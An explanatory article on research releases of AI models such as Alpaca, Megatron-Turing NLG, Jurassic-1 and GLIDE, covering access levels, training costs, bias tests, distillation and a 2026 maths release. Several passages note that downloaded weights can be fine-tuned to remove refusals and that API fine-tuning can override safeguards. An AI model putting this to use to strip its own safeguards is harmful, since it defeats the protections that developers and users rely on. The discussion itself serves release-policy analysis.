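# Research releases of AI models such as Stanford Alpaca, Megatron-Turing NLG, Jurassic-1 and GLIDE: what they reveal and what risks they carry

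## What is a research release of an AI model?

In a research release, a developer publishes material from or about an artificial intelligence (AI) model to share knowledge rather than sell a finished product. The material may be a paper about the model, instructions for training a similar one, a demonstration on a website, or a smaller or altered version of the model. Universities and companies both make such releases. Other researchers can then check the results and build on them. People who mean harm can also build on them, and the developer can rarely take back what others have copied.

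Four models from 2021 to 2023 show how much the practice varies. In August 2021 the Israeli company AI21 Labs began offering software developers a language model called Jurassic-1 as a service. It was a commercial product from the start and is included here as a contrast. In October Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA described Megatron-Turing NLG, then the largest language model of its type, but did not release the model. In December OpenAI published a paper on GLIDE, which makes pictures from written descriptions, but released only a reduced version. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University published the method for making Alpaca, a small model that follows instructions. All four models are now obsolete, but developers still release models in each of these ways.

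### What a model consists of

A language model is a very long calculation that turns a passage of text into numbers, combines them with a huge set of stored numbers, and produces a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. The stored numbers are called weights, or parameters. They start out random, and during training a program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the predictions better. An image generator such as GLIDE learns a different task by the same method. The training program adds noise to pictures and the model learns to predict that noise, so it can later start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left.

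A developer can publish or withhold several things besides the weights. The training data are the texts or images that the model learned from. The code includes the programs that train and run the model. A recipe is the description, code and data that let others train a similar model. The interface is the website or application programming interface (API) through which people use the model. An API lets one program send requests to another.

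Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, groups these parts by what an outsider can do with them. Access to the model lets people query, adapt or examine it. Training data, documentation and test results help people judge its risks. A technical paper, training code and configuration settings help people rebuild it. The groups overlap, since nobody can reproduce a model exactly without its original training data. Research releases often contain the parts that help with rebuilding, which Solaiman rates as high-risk for misuse because other people can repurpose them.

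Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. It starts from the existing model's weights instead of random ones, so it costs far less than training from scratch. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, a language model from Meta, on 52,000 instructions with answers. For comparison, Microsoft and NVIDIA trained Megatron-Turing NLG on 270 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

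Holding a model's weights is different from querying a model hosted by someone else, because a hosted model runs on the developer's computers. The developer can log or filter requests, cap their number, block the user's account or replace the model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, count this control as a benefit of APIs, but they also note that the provider may see sensitive material and that the model can change without notice. Such changes make experiments harder to repeat.

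A user who has the weights can run the model on a machine of their choice. The developer doesn't see the requests, and the model stays the same unless the user changes it. The user can fine-tune it freely, including to remove its refusals. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, often requires the weights.

The line between hosted and downloadable models is a little blurred. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the API, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that this can override its safeguards too, even unintentionally. Hosting does not keep everything secret either. According to Solaiman, the research collective EleutherAI worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by testing them through the API. Still, hosting lets a developer cut off access to a model, which is impossible once other people have downloaded it.

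### The Partnership on AI's definition

*PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* formally defines the term "research release". The guidance is a voluntary framework for organisations that train large general-purpose models. Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit that brings together technology companies, universities and civil society groups, drew on more than 40 institutions for the guidance and took public comments on its first edition until January 2024.

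Under this definition, a research release covers models "released in a restricted manner to demonstrate research concepts, techniques, demos" and fine-tuned versions of existing models. The purpose is to share knowledge and let others build on it. Small individual projects do not count. A developer who is unsure can put three questions to the release, and a yes to any one of them may be enough:

- Does the release showcase research artifacts, such as a model's ingredients, a demo or a fine-tuned version of an existing model?
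- Would commercial use take significant further work before anyone could deploy the model in the real world?
- Does the model have limited functionality, performance and robustness next to commercial equivalents?

The guidance lists three other release types. Open access means the public gets at least the weights, free or under a commercial licence. Restricted API and hosted access means people can use the model only through channels the developer controls. Closed development means only the developer's staff and a few outside testers can use the model.

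These categories overlap, because open, hosted and closed describe who can get access to a model, while "research release" describes why the developer published it and how finished it is. A laboratory that puts the weights of an unpolished experiment online for anyone to download has made both an open release and a research release. Partnership on AI tries to keep the types apart by reserving the other three for full production models, but someone who downloads an experimental model may want to build a product with it even if the laboratory did not. Partnership on AI also notes in its guidance that once weights are openly released, the original developers are in effect unable to decommission the systems that others build with them, and this is true whatever the developer's purpose was.

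Partnership on AI's 2024 edition of the guidance also considers purpose, distinguishing between organisations that distribute models for research, for open-source development and for commercial provision. The entry for research releases lists no example models, so readers have to apply the three questions themselves to classify a particular model.

### Six levels of access

Solaiman leaves purpose aside and ranks releases by how much of the system outsiders can reach. The scale draws on generative systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022, and it has six levels:

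1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system, though the public may know that it exists. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher are examples.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer releases the system in steps, with time between them to look for harm, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019.
3. Hosted: people use the model through a simple interface on the developer's servers. Midjourney's image generator and ChatGPT began this way.
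4. Cloud-based or API: other programs can send requests to the model, and some providers add functions such as fine-tuning. OpenAI first released GPT-3 at this level.
5. Downloadable: people can get the weights, but the developer withholds some other component, such as the training data.
6. Fully open: every component is public. EleutherAI's GPT-J and BLOOM, a multilingual model from a community of more than 1,000 researchers, reached this level.

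Models at the two most open levels are often called open-weight models, since anyone can usually download the weights. Some developers gate the download, which means they give access only to people they approve. The choice between public and gated access is separate from the level of openness, and a developer can also gate a website or an API. Gating works best on a hosted model, where the developer can revoke an account. It is weaker for downloads, since an approved user can pass the file on.

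More open releases make outside audits and research easier, but they also make misuse harder to control. A system's openness can change over time. GPT-2 is classed as a staged release because it first came out in stages, though anyone can download it now.

A published component may be useless to most of the people who are free to take it, and the scale does not account for this. Solaiman, who created the scale, and colleagues later separated release (whether a component is available) from access (whether people can in practice use it), and divided access into three parts. Resourcing covers hardware and money. Technical usability covers interfaces, tools and the skill needed to use a model. Utility covers what people can get out of the system once it runs, such as the languages it handles or the quality of its documentation.

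Meta let anyone download Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, but running it locally required expensive hardware. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that, at early 2025 prices, the graphics processors would cost at least $200,000 for a compressed version of the model and about $300,000 for the model at its original precision, not including servers.

The same reasoning applies to the older models. The memory needed to run a model is roughly its number of weights times the bytes that store each one, plus about a fifth. At two bytes per weight, Alpaca's 7 billion weights need about 17 gigabytes, which a single good graphics card can hold. Megatron-Turing NLG's 530 billion need nearly 1,300 gigabytes, or 16 of the 80-gigabyte processors in the Llama estimate, which would cost some $400,000 at the same prices. If Microsoft and NVIDIA had put the weights online in 2021, few university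 groups could have run them. Conversely, a closed model with a chat window can reach far more people, including harmful users, than an open one that takes an engineer to set up.

### The four models compared

The table shows each model's release status as its developer first announced it, along with the later release of Alpaca's weights and closing of its demo.

| Model | Published | Withheld | Who could use it | Terms |
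|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and NVIDIA, October 2021) | Training method, hardware set-up, list of datasets, test scores | Weights | The announcement offered no outside access | None, since there was nothing to license |
| GLIDE (OpenAI, December 2021) | Paper; code and weights of a smaller, filtered model | The full 3.5-billion-parameter model and the training images | Anyone, for the filtered model only | Meant for research; commercial use not recommended |
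| Alpaca (Stanford University, March 2023) | Training examples, code and a demo; later the weights, in indirect form | Weights, at first | Anyone, for the recipe; demo users until Stanford closed it | Academic research only; commercial use prohibited |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs, August 2021) | Website and API | Weights | Anyone who signed up | Capped output in the open beta; paid commercial use after review |

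Jurassic-1 fits the Partnership on AI's definition badly and belongs under restricted API and hosted access. AI21 Labs' *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1* describes a platform on which developers could build their own applications and services. Customers who wanted to serve the public applied for a custom model. According to AI21 Labs' press release, the company reviewed each application by hand, charged by use, and handled deployment and scaling. Customers therefore needed approval and money, but not the significant further work that marks a research release. The model was also not weaker than its commercial rivals, at least by size, since its 178 billion parameters made it slightly larger than GPT-3. Researchers and students could sign up and experiment, but they were trying out a paid service.

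Megatron-Turing NLG is harder to classify. Microsoft's announcement, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, describes how the model was made in detail, down to the share of training that each of 15 datasets received, so it meets the criterion of showcasing research artifacts. The model was not limited by the standards of its day, and the announcement called it the most powerful of its kind. But Microsoft and NVIDIA released only information about the model that October and gave outsiders no way to use it, so at that point it was also closed development in the Partnership on AI's scheme and stood at the closed end of Solaiman's scale, beside Gopher.

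Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) judged in *GLIDE* that the full version of the model could make convincing disinformation and deepfakes much easier to produce, so they withheld it and released a smaller model trained on filtered data. In its model card, a short document that describes a model and its limits, OpenAI presents the filtered version as a research aid and rates its images as often only "semi-realistic". That rating answers the Partnership on AI's question about limited performance. But anyone could download the weights, so the filtered model also counts as open access.

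Alpaca fits the definition most fully, but its level of release changed. The team first released a recipe and a hosted demo. According to the European Open Source AI Index, it later released the weights as a "diff", a file of the differences between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's that is useful only to someone who also has LLaMA. Even then, Alpaca could not be fully open, because a fine-tuned model can be no more open than its base model, and Meta had not disclosed the data behind LLaMA.

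The terms also differ in how strict they are. OpenAI's model card advises against commercial use of GLIDE (filtered), while Stanford prohibited commercial use of Alpaca. Two of the three reasons Taori and colleagues gave were other companies' terms: LLaMA's non-commercial licence and OpenAI's rules on the model that had generated their training examples. The third concerned what Alpaca might do, since they did not have adequate safety measures.

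### The label and the substance

Companies also use the word "research" for releases that are hard to tell from products. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview", and later products have carried the same label. With this phrase, OpenAI warned users to expect faults and invited their feedback, but it did not hand over the model for study. Solaiman places ChatGPT under hosted access, which limits outside research and generally lets users do little more than type requests and read answers.

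A company's research preview could count as a research release under the Partnership on AI's test. One of the test's three questions mentions demos, one yes may be enough, and a company could describe almost any early chatbot as a demo. The purpose stated in the definition, to let others build on the knowledge, is a better guide. In a research preview, much of the learning is done by the company, from the public's use of the system. Universities also learn from their hosted demos to some extent. The Stanford team asked visitors to report Alpaca's failures, but it had also published how it made the model.

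Labelling a release as research matters because developers and regulators may then expect less care. Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* argued that research releases which demonstrate new techniques do not need guardrails as extensive as those for deployments that could affect millions of users. That is reasonable for a paper or a weak experimental model, but not for a chatbot with a mass audience, even if its developer calls it research.

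The argument is also weak for some genuine research releases. Partnership on AI points out that many open models run on relatively cheap hardware, where misuse may go unmonitored. Releasing a model for research does not change that. It matters more which parts the developer released, who can obtain them, and whether the developer can still withdraw them. Stanford switched off the Alpaca demo, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters, but this did not affect the copies of the recipe that other people had already made.

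## What does a paper reveal when the model itself is withheld?

A paper can explain how to train a model without releasing the model. For example, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Megatron-Turing NLG in October 2021 and described it at length in a January 2022 paper. An outsider can use their figures to work out how much computation the model needed, how long the training took and roughly what the hardware cost.

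### How the training worked

Microsoft and NVIDIA faced two obstacles in training Megatron-Turing NLG. No single graphics processor (GPU) had enough memory for the model, and the calculations would take far too long unless thousands of GPUs worked together efficiently.

Memory is a bigger problem in training than in use. For each weight, the training program stores the weight itself at two levels of precision, a gradient (which tells the program how to adjust the weight), also at two levels, and two running averages that steady the adjustments. In the January paper, Microsoft and NVIDIA put this at 20 bytes per weight, or 10.6 terabytes in all. Each GPU held 80 gigabytes, so these numbers alone would have filled 133 GPUs. The researchers divided the work in three ways at once:

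1. Tensor slicing divides a single layer. A layer mostly multiplies its input by large tables of weights. The researchers cut each table into eight slices, one for each of the eight GPUs in a server. The GPUs have to exchange partial results constantly, so they need the very fast links inside one server.
2. Pipeline parallelism divides the stack of layers. The model had 105 layers, which the researchers spread over 35 servers, three layers to each. Every server passes its results on to the next, as on an assembly line. One complete copy of the model therefore took up 8 × 35 = 280 GPUs.
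3. Data parallelism adds more copies. Each copy works on different passages of text, and the copies then pool their gradients so that they all make the same adjustment.

A pipeline wastes time while it fills and empties. To reduce this, the researchers fed text through in small pieces, called micro-batches, so that all 35 stages could work at once. A pipeline with *p* stages and *m* micro-batches reaches *m* / (*m* + *p* − 1) of its ideal speed. Each training step covered 1,920 passages of text. If every passage is its own micro-batch, eight copies of the model on 280 servers get 240 each and run at 88% of the ideal speed, while twelve copies on 420 servers get 160 each and run at 82%. This is one reason why using 50% more servers made training only 35% faster.

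Readers can estimate the total computation used in training from the size of the model and the amount of text. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradients. With 530 billion weights and 270 billion tokens, the total was about 6 × 530 billion × 270 billion, or 8.6 × 10²³ operations. Some laws now use total training computation as a threshold.

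An outsider can also check the published figures against each other. Each passage was 2,048 tokens long, so a training step covered about 3.9 million tokens, and 270 billion tokens took nearly 69,000 steps. At the step times in the paper, training would take 35 days on 420 servers or 48 days on 280. NVIDIA's Kari Briski told the news site VentureBeat (2021) that training had taken six weeks, which falls between the two estimates.

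### What went into the model

Megatron-Turing NLG's training set held 339 billion tokens from 15 datasets. Eleven came from The Pile, a collection assembled by EleutherAI, and two were snapshots of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Microsoft and NVIDIA weighted the datasets by quality instead of size. OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages, had only 14.8 billion tokens but supplied 19% of the training text, so the model trained on it more than three times. Code from GitHub had 24.3 billion tokens but supplied less than 2%.

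The paper also explains how the researchers cleaned the web pages. They trained a small program to distinguish ordinary web text from text in OpenWebText2, Wikipedia and a set of books, and used its scores to throw out about 80% of the material. They also removed near-duplicates and passages that overlapped with the tests they planned to use. Another developer could use this description to build a similar, but not identical, dataset.

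Some of the most useful details are about what went wrong in training. Larger adjustments to the weights at each step made training less stable, and the model failed to learn at all when its random starting weights varied too widely. A developer would want to know this before spending millions of dollars on a single training run.

### Scores that outsiders could not check

The table gives accuracy in per cent on eight tests. The prompts for the two general models included a few solved examples before each question. Researchers had trained each specialist model for the test it was scored on.

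| Test | Task | GPT-3 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a passage | 86.4 | 87.2 | – |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no from a text | 77.5 | 84.8 | 91.4 |
| RACE-h | Answer questions from English exams | 46.8 | 47.9 | 91.4 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest next action | 79.3 | 82.4 | 93.9 |
| PiQA | Choose the workable way to do a daily task | 82.3 | 83.2 | 90.1 |
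| Winogrande | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 77.7 | 78.9 | 91.3 |
| ANLI | Judge whether one statement follows from another | 34.0 | 39.6 | 51.4 |
| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same meaning twice | 55.3 | 58.5 | 77.9 |

Megatron-Turing NLG had three times as many weights as GPT-3 and beat it on all eight tests, but by less than four points on six of them. The specialist models were still well ahead of both.

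Outsiders had to take these numbers on trust, because only someone with the model's weights could rerun the tests. Microsoft and NVIDIA published two different sets of results for one test, HANS, which measures whether a model follows the grammar of a sentence or merely notices that two sentences share words. In October they reported an accuracy of 60.7% without examples and 70.2% with a few. In January they reported 51.6% and 73.2%. The cause need not be an error, since small changes to a test can move the result this much. The researchers themselves raised one score from 70.2% to 73% just by changing which examples they showed the model.

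The same limit applied to the bias tests. The researchers had taken no measures against bias in training and wanted to document the result. They had the model complete sentences about 323 occupations, and for 78% it gave male words a higher probability than female ones. They also generated hundreds of descriptions of people and listed the most common adjectives. Nearly 80 of the top 100 were the same for men and women, but "beautiful" ranked second for women. The words that distinguished the descriptions of Black people included "lazy", "immoral" and "animalistic". The researchers called the findings on ethnicity "clearly unacceptable for deployment" and advised against using the model in products without countermeasures.

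They deserve credit for publishing this. They also hoped the work would help others develop countermeasures, which was optimistic, because nobody outside the two companies could try one on this model.

### Who could use the recipe

In November 2021 NVIDIA began offering business customers scripts, code and an untrained version of Megatron-Turing NLG. An untrained model's weights are random, so it can do nothing useful until the customer pays to train it.

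VentureBeat judged that most companies could not afford training on this scale, even though NVIDIA rented out ready-made clusters from $90,000 a month. It gave a starting price of $199,000 for one server with eight GPUs. A single copy of the model needed 35 servers, which would have cost about $7 million and taken about a year to get through the training text. The 420 servers that could do it in five weeks would have cost about $84 million.

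The trained weights take up about 1.06 terabytes at 16 bits each. According to NVIDIA, two of the eight-GPU servers could use them to complete a sentence in half a second, while a server without GPUs needed more than a minute. Because Microsoft and NVIDIA kept the weights, anyone else who wanted such a model would have needed at least $7 million and a year, instead of spending about $400,000 on two servers.

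Withholding a large model kept out universities that wanted to study it as well as fraudsters who wanted to misuse it, but did little to hold back wealthy competitors. Huawei, the South Korean company Naver and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had already built very large models, and they too had published papers and kept the models mostly to themselves. Alpaca was a small model, and its recipe was cheap enough for many people to follow.

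### What other researchers learned from it

The most valuable details in the Megatron-Turing NLG paper may have been the model's size, 530 billion weights, and the amount of training data, 270 billion tokens, at least for people who could not afford to train a model this large. Microsoft and NVIDIA noted that the model learned from fewer tokens than its predecessors and took this as a sign that larger models learn faster.

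Five months after the announcement, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text was to train on roughly 20 tokens per weight. Megatron-Turing NLG had about 0.5, and GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher were also much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. To test the idea, the DeepMind team trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tests given to both, and training it took about two-thirds of the computation.

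At 20 tokens per weight, a model of 530 billion weights needs 10.6 trillion training tokens, nearly 40 times the number Microsoft and NVIDIA used. With the same 8.6 × 10²³ operations, the best choice would have been a model of about 85 billion weights trained on 1.7 trillion tokens. It would have fitted on three GPUs instead of fourteen.

The DeepMind researchers could make this comparison without the weights of Megatron-Turing NLG because its size, the amount of training text and its test scores were all public. Publishing these details helped the field correct an expensive mistake, even though hardly anyone could repeat the experiment.

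### Publishing the work of unreleased models

Companies have since become more guarded about their methods. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in 2020, and that Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. It urges AI companies to return to that norm. In mathematics, companies now publish results from their unreleased models instead.

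On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), nearly all of them came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI had started training the model on 28 August, and by 21 September it had solved more than 100 open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

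Microsoft and NVIDIA explained how they had made Megatron-Turing, but outsiders had to trust its scores. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* doesn't give the model's size, training data or hardware, so nobody outside can calculate how many operations its training took, as they can for Megatron-Turing (8.6 × 10²³). But anyone with enough mathematical training can check the proofs.

A proof is also stronger evidence of ability than a test score. A model can do well on a test because the answers were in its training data, which is why Microsoft and NVIDIA removed passages that overlapped with the tests. An open problem has no known answer to memorise, although the model may still use ideas from earlier papers.

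Many of the proofs have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% had a complete Lean version four days after the release. A person still has to confirm that the Lean version states the right problem, but that is usually far less work than checking the proof. Experts have to check the other papers. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error in an argument that two of them took from the third (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech and colleagues mention 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for advanced mathematics.

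The proofs do not show how often the model fails, because companies choose what to publish. In *first proof submissions*, an earlier set of results, OpenAI acknowledged that people had picked some of the proofs as the best of a few attempts. Around the start of August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten solutions by another internal model. Willison (2026), who writes a blog about AI, noted that the company had not disclosed how many problems the model had failed to solve.

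In October OpenAI disclosed that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so the 372 on which it made progress were roughly 9% of the total. By OpenAI's count it fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the 4,000. Leech and colleagues compare the 9% with a 45% success rate that OpenAI had announced earlier. The 4,000 problems may have been harder than the earlier set, but outsiders cannot tell unless they know which problems the model failed on and how OpenAI chose them.

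Costs are also hard to determine. OpenAI stated that an average result in the October release took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium subscription, but only OpenAI can convert that into operations or electricity. Leech and colleagues guess that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, including them makes the cost per result about eleven times higher. OpenAI put the tokens for its ten August results at roughly $2,000 in total, while Willison understood the company to mean up to $2,000 for each.

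Mathematicians had asked for better records before the October release. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) drew on more than 600 replies from the mathematical community. It was written by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians and physicists who advise AI companies without pay. The group wanted companies to publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result. It also wanted to know how companies chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty their models had failed to solve. OpenAI met some of these requests by publishing the number of attempts and an average for computing. However, it summarised the model's reasoning for only ten results, and Leech and colleagues found prompts for only the same ten.

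AGMAI also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, because laboratories could get ahead of the rest of the field. OpenAI defended the practice as a way to develop better tools for scientists, and wrote that it was working to release the model responsibly. Fuller records would help mathematicians judge the results, but would not settle this disagreement, because mathematicians still couldn't use the model on new problems.

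Outsiders also cannot judge from the proofs whether the model is safe. OpenAI's October announcement covers the proofs, the reasoning summaries, the computing and the number of attempts, but includes no safety tests. A model that solves open problems in mathematics may also be good at finding flaws in software, but a proof does not show whether the model would refuse to help an attacker. Withholding the model prevents strangers from misusing it, but also keeps independent researchers from looking for its faults. Microsoft and NVIDIA also withheld their model, but they published its bias test results, including the bad ones.

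## What did Stanford Alpaca reveal by publishing its recipe?

Stanford's recipe for Alpaca showed that a small team could take a model that only continues text and teach it to follow instructions by training it on a stronger model's answers. Following the recipe cost less than $600, compared with at least $7 million for Megatron-Turing NLG, and an outsider published a working imitation the day after the announcement. In 2023 it was unclear how much ability the weaker model gains this way, and in 2026 the United States and China are arguing over the same question.

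### How to make an Alpaca

A newly trained language model such as LLaMA only continues text. If a user types a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers fix this by fine-tuning the model on instructions with good answers, but paying people to write tens of thousands of them is expensive. Taori and colleagues adapted self-instruct, a method in which a language model writes most of the examples:

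1. They took 175 instructions with answers that people had written for the original self-instruct project.
2. They showed some of these to text-davinci-003, a model that OpenAI offered through its API, and asked it for more, 20 at a time.
3. They collected 52,000 different instructions, each with text-davinci-003's answer. About 40% also came with material to work on, such as an article to summarise. OpenAI's charges were less than $500, or about a cent per example.
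4. They fine-tuned the version of LLaMA with 7 billion weights on these examples. This took three hours on eight A100s, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, and cost less than $100.

Stanford's project notes list the remaining settings. The model went through the examples three times, and the program adjusted the weights after every 128 examples, or about 1,200 times in all. It used at most 512 tokens of each example, so the run covered at most 80 million tokens. At six operations per weight per token, training took at most 3.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 1/250,000 of the number needed for Megatron-Turing NLG.

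The $600 covered only the final stage of Alpaca's development, though, since Meta had already paid to train LLaMA and OpenAI to train text-davinci-003. In The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), Tatsunori Hashimoto, who supervised the project, attributed much of Alpaca's performance to LLaMA and called the dataset "just a combination of known ideas".

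### Ninety wins to eighty-nine

The five students on the team compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The team was surprised that such a small model did so well, and described the two models as having "very similar performance".

That is a win rate of 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 58%, which is too wide to show whether one model was slightly better than the other. The test set had 252 instructions, and the announcement doesn't explain what happened to the other 73. If they were ties and each counts as half a win, the interval narrows to about 45% to 55%. The instructions were also mostly short everyday requests, such as writing an email or a social media post, which a model can handle decently without knowing very much.

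For a larger test soon afterwards, much the same team paid crowdworkers to judge answers to 805 instructions, including the original 252 (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023, *AlpacaFarm*). The crowdworkers preferred Alpaca to text-davinci-003 in 40.7% of cases, so the first test had probably overstated Alpaca's quality a little. They preferred the original LLaMA to text-davinci-003 in only 6.5%. Fine-tuning had made the model far more useful, though still not quite as good as text-davinci-003.

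Dubois and colleagues trained a version on only 10,000 of the examples, and it had a win rate of 44.3%. The larger set had brought little or no benefit, though they didn't think it had really made the model worse. This suggests that about $100 worth of OpenAI's answers would have been enough.

Alpaca did worse still when GPT-4 was the judge. In *AlpacaEval*, an automatic test from the same laboratory, it beat text-davinci-003 only 26.5% of the time. Length probably explains some of that drop, since GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers, the test used longer answers from text-davinci-003, and Alpaca's were short.

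### Style and knowledge

In all these tests, judges choose the answer they prefer, and they may prefer one that is wrong. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined this problem in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of data from ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

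The researchers then tested factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, and found no improvement over the original models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| A broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 factual questions and answers from ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

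ChatGPT scored 31. The broad mix made the models worse at answering factual questions, while a much smaller set of relevant examples brought the larger model more than halfway to ChatGPT's score.

The broad imitations had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, while the best-trained imitation did so 81% of the time. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of LLaMA's answers and 98% of the imitation's. Alpaca had the same weakness. In an example from its own announcement, it fluently named Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital, though the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

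Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a little fine-tuning mostly helps a model draw on knowledge it already has. Using a larger base model improved scores far more than adding imitation data did. They argued that a developer would need a better base model or an enormous and more varied set of examples to match ChatGPT across many tasks.

### What distillation transfers now

Developers now have better base models and far more examples. They usually call the technique distillation, although Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that they use the term loosely. In the original technique, the student model learns from the probabilities the teacher model assigns to possible next tokens. Companies don't expose enough of this information through their APIs, so outsiders have to train on the text alone.

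Text from newer models is more informative because they write out their reasoning before they answer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Before training, the model solved under 1% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Training on questions and answers alone raised this to 3%, while training on the reasoning of three commercial models raised it to between 52% and 55%. On MATH, a harder set, the model reached 11% after training on answers alone and only 12% to 16% after training on reasoning. Part of the gain on GSM8K may come from learning to work through problems in steps, which the model could do only where it knew enough mathematics.

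Larger students keep much more of their teacher's ability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with smaller models distilled from it. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions. A student with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, about 27 times the most that Gudibande and colleagues tried. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computation, though probably not ten times less. It also warns that distilled models may do better on popular tests than elsewhere.

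The older finding about narrow training still holds up fairly well. In *Imprinting* (2026), student models improved on the test closest to their training material and mostly stayed near their starting scores on two others. They also picked up the teacher's safety behavior, becoming more cautious or more tolerant of harm depending on which version of the teacher had trained them. This effect was consistent for one family of teachers and weaker for another. Gudibande and colleagues saw something similar in 2023, when their imitation models became less toxic as they copied ChatGPT's refusals.

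"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" was too pessimistic about teaching reasoning through imitation, at least when the student model is already capable. But it still describes Alpaca well. With 52,000 short answers and a 7-billion-parameter model, the Stanford team could copy text-davinci-003's style much more easily than its knowledge.

### Does a public recipe make the weights harmless?

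Taori and colleagues accepted that publishing the recipe would show what was feasible and so help more people, including bad actors, to build harmful models. They judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, because publication would also alert defenders and give academics a model to study. They argued that once the recipe was public, releasing the data, code and weights would add little further risk, because the recipe was so simple.

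Withholding the recipe probably would not have kept the idea secret for long. The self-instruct method was already public, and Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford, told The Stanford Daily that "the race was on" as soon as LLaMA came out. Some of the hoped-for research also followed, including Gudibande and colleagues' study of the method's flaws. But the team's claim about the weights cannot justify publishing the recipe, since the team itself had made the recipe public. That decision has to rest on weighing the benefits against the risks, which the announcement does in a few sentences.

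The claim about the weights is easier to test, because Stanford held them back for a month. Eric J. Wang, a Stanford graduate, started *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023) on 13 March, the day Stanford announced Alpaca, and published a trained model by the next evening. Wang used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Stanford estimated that this cuts the memory needed for fine-tuning from 112 gigabytes to about 28. Wang's version trained in under five hours on one consumer graphics card, and Wang judged its answers comparable to Alpaca's, with perhaps more small mistakes.

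Others followed quickly, before Stanford had released any weights. Jeffrey reported in *Stanford pulls Alpaca chatbot citing "hallucinations," costs, and safety concerns* that within a week people had Alpaca running on Pixel phones and on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a credit card. On 21 March Willison (2023) quoted a user who, while on a plane, had asked a 13-billion-weight Alpaca running on their own machine for help with physics.

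A recipe is still harder to use than a finished model. Wang needed programming skill, a good graphics card and several hours, while later users only had to download the result and run it. But one capable person can do the work for everyone else, which is why withholding Alpaca's weights achieved so little. The recipe's simplicity mattered mainly because it made such a person easy to find.

The team also grouped the data with the code and weights, which understates what the data contributed. Wang's first upload already included Stanford's file of 52,000 examples. Without it, Wang would have needed an OpenAI account and perhaps a few hundred dollars, and OpenAI could in principle have noticed the requests and blocked them. Publishing the examples removed the one step at which a company could have intervened. Wang also needed LLaMA, which Meta gave only to approved researchers but which had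 already leaked.

The argument therefore applies only when the remaining work is cheap and the necessary materials are available. It could not have justified publishing the weights of Megatron-Turing NLG, because outsiders following the public recipe would still have had to spend millions of dollars.

### The demo's safeguards and the later release of weights

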